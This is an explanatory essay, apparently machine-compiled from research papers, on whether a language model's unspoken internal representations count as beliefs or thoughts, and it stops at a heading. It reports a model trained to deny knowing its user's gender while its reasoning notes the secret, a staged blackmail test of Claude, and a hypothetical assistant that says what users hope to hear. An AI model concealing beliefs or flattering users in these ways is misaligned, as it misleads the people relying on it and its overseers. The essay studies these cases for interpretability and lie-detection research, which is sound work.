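# Do a language model's unspoken internal representations count as its beliefs or thoughts?

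## What does it mean for a model to represent something it does not say?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and computes what is likely to come next. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, receives the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, reports a pattern for "spider" in the model's internal activity partway through the computation. That pattern could be described as an unspoken thought, or as an intermediate value in a calculation that is no more a thought than the carried digit in long addition. Which description fits depends partly on what the words "thought" and "belief" require, and partly on what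 the pattern does inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and directions

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer of the model in turn reads this vector, *h*, and adds its own output, *f*, to give *h* + *f*. Attention, a mechanism inside the layers, also lets each position use the vectors at earlier positions. Without it, the last position in the spider prompt, which holds "is", would have no access to "webs".

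At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than the identity of its own token. At the top, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the next token from among the high-scoring ones. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The numbers computed between the bottom and the top are the model's activations. "Spider" appeared in these activations, which readers of the text don't see.

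A model's activations are lists of numbers, or vectors. The usual working assumption about how they represent concepts is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's activations. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, and a vector represents "spider" to the extent that it points in the spider direction. Because vectors add, the same vector can also represent "legs" and "eight". Looking for a single spider neuron would be a mistake because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, individual neurons often encode information about several concepts at once. The linear representation hypothesis is unproven, and tools that look for directions could miss a concept that the model stores in some other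 form.

The tool that found "spider" is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later, on average over a thousand sample prompts. Averaging reduces the influence of effects peculiar to a single prompt, so the direction is one the model is generally disposed to put into words. The J-space is the part of the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

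Later arguments rest on four kinds of experiment. In one of them, probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one property from a model's activations. The probe typically takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. Probing leaves the model unchanged, while in the other three kinds of experiment researchers change the activations and observe what the model does next.

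Steering adds a concept's vector *v* to the activations *h* with strength α, giving *h* + α*v*. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a user study in which 190 participants rated text from a model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. The steering amplified the intended emotion. Ablation removes a representation, for example by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*, to see what the model can no longer do.

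A swap replaces the representation of one concept with that of another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the activation vector *h* contains an amount *a* of "spider" and an amount *b* of "ant". Swapping the amounts gives the new vector *h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*(spider) + (*a* − *b*)*v*(ant). With "ant" in place of "spider", the model answers "6". The swap is one of a family of methods called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) concentrates on the version that overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The narrower swap is useful because overwriting activations this way can carry over much besides the concept of interest.

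### Decodable, used and reportable

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns their requirements into three criteria for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

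Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the error only if something in the model represents parts of speech and got this word wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be right for some explanatory purposes, but a discussion of belief can hardly do without the criterion, since a state that could not be false would be an odd candidate for a belief. Harding also limits the criteria to components of a system, so meeting them does not yet show that the model as a whole believes anything.

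The information criterion is the easiest to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. Information in a model's activations is decodable if an outside observer can read it, with a probe or by other means. In the same sense, if a colleague slept badly, that fact may be decodable from the dark rings under her eyes. But the rings don't affect what she does, so covering them with make-up would leave her just as slow in the morning meeting.

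The same gap appears in models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a measure of distance within the nested structure, and the top-of-stack bracket (the most recently opened one that still needed closing) from the activations. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. The two interventions differ in kind, so the comparison is imperfect, but the near-zero effect of the ablations is what one would expect if depth and distance, like rings under the eyes, could be read from the outside but were not used by the network.

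A model uses a representation if it affects what the model goes on to compute or say. People use plenty of information that they cannot state. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013) describes an experiment in which psychologists at Vanderbilt and Kobe universities gave 100 people a typing test and then a blank keyboard to fill in. The participants averaged 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy, but in 80 seconds they could correctly place only about 15 letters on the blank keyboard. Typists have information about the position of every letter that guides their fingers, even though they cannot say where many of the letters are.

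Finally, a representation is reportable if the model could correctly put it into words when asked. A model may never mention a reportable representation, just as most people can say what they had for breakfast but go through the day without mentioning it. A model's silence about a representation is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't report it.

Whether something is decodable depends on the observer's tools, so the three properties do not quite form a hierarchy in which each presupposes the one below. For example, the logit lens, an older relative of the J-lens, applies the model's final scoring step directly to intermediate layers. Its output is often gibberish at earlier layers where the J-lens finds recognisable concepts. The model was already doing whatever it does with those concepts before anyone had a tool that could read them.

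### Four ways of being unspoken

Some contents are unspoken only because the model has not written them yet. Asked to complete a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the second line with "fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line.

"Spider" is different because the model would not have said it later either. The prompt asked for the number of legs, not the animal's name. Much of what a model represents about grammar is unspoken for the same reason. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the label "adjective" appeared nowhere in the J-lens readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and the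 label appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the passage. The model followed the grammar both times, but the question changed whether the grammatical category took a form that the lens could decode as a word.

A model can also withhold information that shapes its other answers, even when a user asks for it directly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente". When the user asks whether the model believes the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information.

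The model may be unable to put other contents into words at all, like the typist's missing letters. The obvious candidates lie outside the J-space, which accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the Anthropic researchers removed the J-space part of the model's representation of a concept and injected the rest, the model seldom reported noticing the concept. The lens alone is limited evidence, however, because it can identify only concepts that have a single token to themselves. For example, it shows "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model) as two separate words. The model might still be able to describe such a concept in a sentence.

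It is not always clear why a model leaves something unsaid. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails that give it both a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". This readout does not show whether the model was about to say so, was keeping its suspicion to itself, or simply had no occasion to mention it. Finding out would require at least asking the model directly, and a denial would not show whether it was withholding the content or was unable to report it.

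### Why written reasoning counts as speech

Many current models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, in a passage called a chain of thought or scratchpad. For the present question, this passage counts as speech, even though products often hide it from the user and it can seem like the model's private thinking. The model produces it token by token, just as it produces the answer, and anyone with the transcript can read it without a probe or a lens. A model therefore verbalises a content when it puts that content into any text it produces, including its reasoning.

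Some evidence also suggests that writing a step down changes how the model handles it. When the Anthropic researchers ablated the most active J-space contents and gave the model school mathematics problems, it coped considerably better if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, written and silent steps can play the same role in reaching an answer, but only silent steps raise the problem of how an observer could know they occurred.

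By this standard, the model with the secret about its user's gender verbalises the secret in its reasoning, though it withholds it from the reply. The reasoning contains the words "I do know the user is female", followed by a reminder to deny it. Cooney and colleagues built their models this way because they needed cases in which they could check what the model believed. It would be much harder to show that a model was keeping the same secret if it never wrote it down anywhere.

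### Honesty, error and belief

Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the speaker believes it is false. (Everyday usage tends to add an intention to deceive.) Suppose a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but it is sincere and wrong if the training has changed its belief. Neither description fits if the model has only learned to produce the sentence and has no view about the sky. The sentence is the same in all three cases. This is a practical problem for people who build lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that others had trained to conceal something, and for most of them found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

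Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same worry about deliberate deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will conclude, and would act differently if that belief changed. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice looks more like the opossum. To tell the cases apart, Smith and colleagues suggest making small changes to the model's situation and checking whether its behaviour shifts as the supposed belief would predict. They add that for current models there may sometimes be no determinate answer.

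Reading a model's activations sometimes reveals a different answer from the one in its text. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe on a model's activations picks out the answer that the evidence supports on yes/no questions about cause and effect, while the model's stated answer follows common sense instead. The paper describes this as "the hidden state knows, the answer does not say so". But a successful probe shows only that the right answer can be decoded from the activations. To establish that the model knows the answer, one would have to show at least that the model uses the information somewhere, and then say what else knowing or believing requires.

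## What would make an internal state a belief?

Correct information inside a model is not enough for a belief. A dictionary carries the information that a tern is a seabird, and tracks in the snow carry the information that a fox crossed the garden, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use examples of this kind to argue against the inference that language models know things, and therefore believe them, because they answer many questions correctly. People can also come to know things by consulting an object that knows nothing itself.

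Suppose a user asks a travel assistant built on a language model whether the city museum is open on Mondays, and the model replies that it is. A probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's activations classifies "The museum is open on Mondays" as false. Does the model believe that the museum is open on Mondays, or that it is closed, or does it believe neither?

### Three accounts of belief

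Representationalists, among them the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. If a tourist believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, that state and her wish to see the paintings together lead her to go on Tuesday. The state also leads her to conclude that the museum café will be closed on Mondays. The probe has found only a candidate for such a state in the travel assistant. Suppose the model plans a week in the city with the museum on Tuesday, and altering the state moves the visit to Monday. Then the state plays at least part of a belief's causal role, and a representationalist has reason to say that the model believes the museum is closed and told the user otherwise. If altering the state changes nothing, the model carries the information only in the way the snow does.

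On the simplest dispositionalist view, someone believes that the museum is closed if she is disposed to behave as if it were. Eric Schwitzgebel's version considers a whole pattern of speech, action and reaction. The assistant's "yes" is one piece of that pattern, and a dispositionalist would want many more, such as whether the model sends people to the museum on wet Mondays and whether it treats a user's report of locked doors as news. If it behaves as though the museum were closed except when somebody asks outright, the belief that it is closed fits its behaviour better than the belief that it is open. The probe's reading doesn't settle the question by itself, but it may help predict what the model would do in untested situations.

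Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains sufficiently complex behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein stress in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that on this view beliefs and desires must be attributed together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Two combinations fit the assistant's answer. It may believe that the museum is open and want to inform the user, or it may believe that the museum is closed and want to please a user who clearly hopes to visit on Monday. One could test this by having a museum guard who hopes for Mondays off ask the same question. The first combination predicts that the model will still say "open", and the second predicts "closed". An interpretationist would choose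 the combination that predicts better over many such cases, regardless of what the activations contain.

If the hidden state guides everything except the direct answer, then under all three accounts the model can count as believing that the museum is closed. But suppose the model always plans around the Monday closure, and researchers find no state that represents the closure and affects the plans. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can still attribute the belief. Representationalists cannot do so until somebody finds such a state, and if none exists, they must deny that the model has the belief.

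In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein thought representationalists would find the question easier to answer, because researchers can inspect a model's internals completely but have much more limited behavioural evidence than they do for people. That contrast is weaker now that researchers can put a model in charge of company email and watch what it does. Even a system confined to text can act in a relevant sense, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue. They cite experiments with bargaining games in which GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share when responding to a proposed split if it had already played the proposer.

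Behaviour can also yield a measure of how strongly a model believes something. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of assenting, *as*(*p*), and every way of dissenting, *ds*(*p*). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For the travel assistant, this measure will give a high credence that the museum is open, because it uses only the model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limit. They say that their measure covers "revealed belief" and will not work for a model that can lie, and they doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of its text. That doubt is harder to maintain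 for the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing a user's gender, because the models' answers to the direct question were a poor guide to their other behavior.

### When the answers keep changing

All three accounts require some consistency in a model's behaviour. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist sceptical of belief talk about models, and others have observed that a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a very different answer. The travel assistant might say that the museum is open on Mondays, then list the museum when a user asks what is closed on Mondays. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist will struggle to find one set of beliefs and desires that explains both answers. A representationalist also has a problem, because a state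 that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not be playing the role of a belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. The first is that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another was writing yesterday. On this view, one could ask what GPT-4 believes in a particular conversation, but not what it believes in general. This reply also doesn't explain why a model would change its answer halfway through a single conversation. The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the shifting answers are lies. That could be true, but without independent evidence of the belief or the goal, it would excuse any inconsistency. If the goal is to please the user, the answers should follow what the user seems to want, and should stay the same when the question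 is reworded in ways that give no hint of it.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more relaxed about unreliability, since people also give many wrong answers. He takes consistently right answers to suggest that a model has a true belief, and consistently wrong answers to suggest a false one. If the answer depends on the prompt, the model seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief. He compares this to what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". For example, a commuter whose train has moved from 8.20 to 8.10 might tell colleagues the new time without hesitation, but still arrive at the platform at 8.20 on half his mornings. It is sensible to say that he partly believes the train leaves at 8.10, because a plain yes or no would mislead.

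In-between belief is different from a credence of 0.5. Someone who was 50 per cent sure of the time would check the timetable, whereas the commuter is confident on both kinds of morning. A measure that averages a model's answers could give 0.5 in either case.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, a language model now several generations old, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Chalmers recounts that a model edited in this way also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when later researchers gave it the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. The edit had produced some, but not all, of the dispositions of a person who believes that the tower is in Rome.

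The word "belief" covers two kinds of state. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while she is asleep, which philosophers call a dispositional belief. An occurrent belief is one that is active at the time, and Chalmers prefers to call it a judgement. He suggests that a neural network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) would encode dispositional beliefs, while its activations would encode judgements. On this view, a probe that reads activations tests for judgements. To show that a model has a lasting belief, researchers would need to find the same judgement whenever the subject comes up.

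The distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs also bears on an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that believers ought to change their beliefs given strong contrary evidence, and that people are only obliged to do what they can do, so a believer must be able to change its mind. A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model can still learn from what it reads in a conversation. If the user pastes in the museum's new opening hours, the model can base its judgments on them until the conversation ends. They conclude that Helton's argument could rule out dispositional beliefs in a model without ruling out occurrent ones.

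### Four standards for a representation of truth

The usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An economist can ask a person for her confidence *x* in a claim, then pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out false. She expects to earn the most by answering honestly. A model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, which marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and which the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards for such a representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

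To be accurate, an internal state must correctly mark as true or false most of the sentences on which the model should have true beliefs, given its training. A state that sorted sentences by length would fail, because it would treat "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Chile" alike. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and leaves difficult ones, such as monetary policy, for later. But on settled questions, truth is correlated with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Some early truth probes worked on simple sentences but failed when researchers added sentences containing "not".

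A state fails the standard of coherence if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. A method of reading these marks that works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author" must also work for the two joined by "and". (This requirement is related to the generality constraint, the idea that a thinker must be able to recombine the concepts it has.) One can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent believer will not be confident of both. However, a state can easily be coherent without tracking what is true in the real world. One that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be perfectly coherent while marking "A famous detective lived in Baker Street" as true.

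Uniformity means that truth is marked the same way across subjects. An internal state would fail if it separated true statements from false ones about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities, or if the direction that meant "true" for numbers meant "false" for cities.

Finally, the model must use the representation as a believer uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. The representation fails this standard if the model still recommends the umbrella on the grounds that it will keep the person dry.

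Use is the hardest of the four to test in general, because a belief's effects depend on the believer's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they write opposite things. Changing the travel assistant's representation of the museum from closed to open should make it more likely to say "open" if its goal is to inform, and "closed" if its goal is to mislead.

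The standards reflect both a view of what beliefs do and a view of which states are worth calling beliefs when interpreting a model. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model fed misleading data could have reasonable but false beliefs, and they choose accuracy over reasonableness largely because it is easier to test. They also accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in a sense, though it would lack a single representation of truth. So a state that fails the accuracy or uniformity standard might still be a belief, though a mistaken or hard-to-find one. Failing the use standard is stronger evidence against belief, at least for a representationalist, because the state then lacks the causal role of a belief. The standards also don't specify how stable a belief must be over time, so a state could meet all four in one conversation and disappear in the next.

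### What a representation needs, and what a belief needs besides

Two of these standards closely match Harding's criteria for representing any property at all: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding also turns each criterion into a test. Suppose *Z* is the property of being a noun or a verb, and *h* is the activation when the model reads a word. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

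I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

the uncertainty about *Z* before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, if one measures it as cross-entropy, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the initial uncertainty is one bit, so a probe with an expected error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

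To test whether a model uses the information in an internal state, we ablate that information and check whether the model does worse. This ablation is hard to design because nobody knows exactly how the model's later layers read the information. Harding therefore requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain, where a plausible probe is one that could stand in for what those layers do.

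The intervention must also leave the model's other information intact. Suppose a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" correctly gives a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". A researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the difference disappears. This suggests that the model was using that information, unless the erasure also disrupted its analysis of the sentence's structure, which could have caused the change instead. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention. In practice, researchers can only approximate this because they cannot check every property.

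The test for misrepresentation is to move the state towards the word's correct label. If the model's output improves, the state had been misrepresenting the word.

Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy standard to Harding's information criterion and their use standard to her use criterion. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for belief, because anything that marks sentences as true can mark false ones as true. Coherence and uniformity have no general counterpart in Harding's scheme, nor should they, because a state that marks nouns does not have to stand in logical relations to anything.

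Harding also defines use relative to a particular task, and *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should avoid this. The objection is stronger for belief, because a single belief can serve many tasks. A tourist who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays can use that belief to plan her week, explain an empty car park or win an argument. A state that served only one narrow task would look more like what Stephen Stich called a subdoxastic state, which carries information and contributes to beliefs without being one.

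### Can a model trained on text represent the world?

So far, the discussion has assumed that some of a model's activations are about museums and umbrellas. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system could not acquire such representations by learning from text alone. In their thought experiment, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses at length, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate one of the islanders. One islander then invents a catapult and writes about it. The octopus has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands, and according to Bender and Koller, it would not know what the message is about.

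One reply is that the octopus is connected to the islands, though indirectly. Similarly, cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes a model's activations. Representation also doesn't always require the thing represented to be a cause. A falling barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't make it fall, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable enough reader could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see from what they can observe. The argument as it stands also doesn't apply to models that take in images as well as text.

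Goldstein and Levinstein say that the octopus carries information about catapults, but they do not claim that it understands them. They say the story does not make clear whether the octopus has an internal representation that matches the structure of a catapult and affects its predictions. Researchers can look for such representations in a real model. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who trained probes on the activations of Llama 2, a text-only model from 2023, and recovered a recognisable map of the world. A probe result like this shows only that the information can be decoded, but it counts against the claim that a model trained on text learns nothing beyond patterns of words.

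### Does belief have to aim at truth?

Hofweber and colleagues grant that models represent the world, as the sceptics' opponents argue, and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. If someone imagines that she is head chef at a French restaurant, her imagining isn't defective just because she is not, but a belief that she is would be, even if it made her more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers express this difference by saying that belief aims at truth, meaning that being true is part of what a belief is supposed to achieve.

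Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of existing text, a stage called pre-training. By this measure, an internal state works as it should if it helps the model predict text. A true picture of the world will usually help, but if a false and simpler picture predicted the text better, nothing would be wrong with it. On this argument, the false picture would therefore not be a belief. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training do not generally have beliefs.

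They make the same point about coherence. A model learns from text full of contradictions, unlike people, who learn from a world that contains none. A pre-trained model that gives both a claim and its denial a credence above 0.5 may therefore be doing what its training requires.

A common response to sceptics is that predicting text and tracking truth are compatible. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. This defeats the simple argument that a model which only predicts the next word cannot know anything. It doesn't quite answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model may track truth as a means of predicting text but deny that this makes truth the standard its states must meet.

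The main question is whether a part of a system can have a different standard from the whole. Hearts suggest that it can. Evolution favoured hearts because they helped animals to reproduce, but a heart that does not pump is defective even in an animal with a dozen offspring. Similarly, if training kept a state because it distinguished true sentences from false ones, then distinguishing them could be that state's function, and the state would be malfunctioning when it misclassified a sentence. Whether training has produced such a state in a given model is an empirical question, and the fact that the model began as a text predictor does not settle it.

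Hofweber and colleagues see other ways a model's states could acquire truth as an aim. Developers usually fine-tune a pre-trained model on human ratings of its answers, and its states can acquire this aim if the raters reward truthfulness. Training on text selected for being true might have the same effect, as might a camera that connects the model to its surroundings. They concede that raters can reward only what seems true to them. Raters also reward helpfulness and elegance, which can conflict with truth. Part of the travel assistant's training may have favoured a state that gets the museum's hours right, while another part favoured telling people what they hope to hear.

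### Whole propositions, and attitudes to them

A belief requires a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts leaves out how they fit together. In his example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, if a tool such as the J-lens gave a richer readout in the museum case, with "museum", "Monday" and "closed" all active when the model answered, that would not be enough to show that the model believed the museum was closed on Monday.

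Belief also requires an attitude to that proposition. A system can believe that members of some group are often refused loans, aim to make that true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. The proposition is the same in each case, but the system is likely to act very differently. In the travel assistant, "the museum is closed on Monday" could be the model's own judgement or a possibility it considered and rejected.

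Chalmers therefore asks for what he calls propositional interpretability, with thought logging as a concrete goal. A thought logger would use facts about a model's computation, and about its surroundings where they matter, to produce a running list of the model's most important attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal logger would also record which attitudes were the reasons for which others. For the travel assistant, it would ideally record a judgement about Monday and a goal concerning the user, and show that both were reasons for the reply.

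Existing methods only partly recover propositions from a model's activations. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries, then used a third to work out which name went with which country. This produced simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but the researchers had to decide in advance to look for people and countries. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into millions of separate features, are more open-ended, but most of these features represent concepts rather than propositions, and some don't represent concepts either. A feature that is active when a model flatters its user may reflect a habit of flattery, which a model can have without having the concept. The later J-lens needs no advance list of topics beyond the model's own vocabulary, but it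 also produces separate words rather than propositions.

Attitudes are even harder to identify. A probe for truth can detect something like belief, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. He expects the whole research programme to take decades.

Chalmers thinks researchers need not wait for agreement on whether models have minds. They can work with what he calls generalised propositional attitudes, which require only that a system represent how things are or aim at how they should be. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. In this sense, the travel assistant could have a model of the museum's hours and a goal of pleasing the user, whether or not it has beliefs and desires in the full sense. Chalmers suspects that there are several notions of belief in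 the full sense, and that disputes over which of them is really belief will be at least partly verbal. If he is right, the disagreement between the three accounts matters less, but someone would still have to find out whether the state the probe picked out affects where the model sends people on a Monday.

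## Must a thought be reportable, and what does it take to have a concept?

Suppose that the state in the travel assistant does affect its recommendations, so that it always plans around the museum's Monday closure. But when a user asks whether the museum opens on Mondays, it replies that it doesn't know, however the user words the question and whatever answer the user seems to want. People who believe that a museum is closed can normally say so. The model's state guides its planning as a belief would, but the model can't report it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a state counts as a belief.

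### Beliefs, thoughts and concepts

Dispositional beliefs, also called standing beliefs, differ from occurrent thoughts, which need not be judgements. Someone can wonder whether the museum might be closed without believing that it is. Even a sincere judgement may fall short of a standing belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses a woman who sincerely judges that the races are intellectually equal but whose automatic reactions don't fit what she says. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equal in this way or that she doesn't.

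A concept differs from both because it cannot be true or false. Someone who has the concept of a museum can believe that the museum is closed, wish that it were open or wonder what museums are for. Having the concept means being able to think such things, and it doesn't require any beliefs about this museum. The "spider" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a candidate for a concept in use. To find a thought, we would also have to show what the model was thinking about spiders, such as that they are the animals that spin webs.

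### Stich's subdoxastic states

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) asks what separates beliefs from the states that help produce them. An English speaker who hears "The children was asleep" comes to believe that the sentence is ungrammatical. Her mind presumably stores the information about grammar that led her to this belief, but she may be unable to state the rule unless she has studied grammar.

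Depth perception works in a similar way. Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it. The patterns contained no other clue to depth, so the viewers' visual systems must have registered the shift, even though the viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer.

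Stich uses the term "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, for the states that store the grammar and register the shift. They differ from beliefs in two ways, the first of which is access. A cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and if she is paralysed or wants to mislead the questioner, the content will still come to mind. Stich makes an exception for beliefs that some mechanism actively blocks, like the repressed beliefs of psychoanalysis, but he is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness. The exception supports attributing a belief to the model that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing its user's gender. Its denials are not evidence against the belief, because training created the block and the model still writes the user's gender in its reasoning.

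The other difference is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to any other, given suitable further beliefs. A linguist who believes a certain rule of grammar, and also believes that the rule would mean Chomsky is seriously mistaken, will probably conclude that he is. An ordinary speaker whose mind merely stores the rule will not reach this conclusion, even if she too believes that the rule would mean Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

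The restriction applies to a state's causes as well as its effects. Someone can come to believe that a dot has shifted on her left retina because an optician tells her so, but nothing the optician says is likely to put her visual system into the state that registers a shift. This suggests a test for models. If a state that represents the museum as closed is a belief, a user's report of locked doors and a notice on the museum's website should each be able to produce it.

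Stich's hardest case comes from experiments by E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, perhaps with help from the subdoxastic state, rather than recall one they already had.

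Models raise the same difficulty. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention that language models count the characters in a line, which helps them predict where it will break. The count does not normally appear in the J-space, but it does when a task requires the model to work with it. Dehaene and Naccache interpret this as the same information moving from automatic to accessible processing. The task may instead prompt the model to form a new judgement based on the count, as in Stich's account of the photographs, and a correct answer afterwards doesn't show which happened.

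Stich also responds to Gilbert Harman, who held that perception involves inference all the way from the retina. Harman took inference to be a relation between beliefs, so he concluded that retinal stimulations are beliefs too. Stich accepts that perception may well involve inference, but drops the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. His reply also applies to the spider prompt. The step from "spider" to "8" resembles an inference, but on Stich's view the pattern could still be subdoxastic. To tell whether it is, one would want to know how many other inferences it could enter.

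### When the two marks come apart

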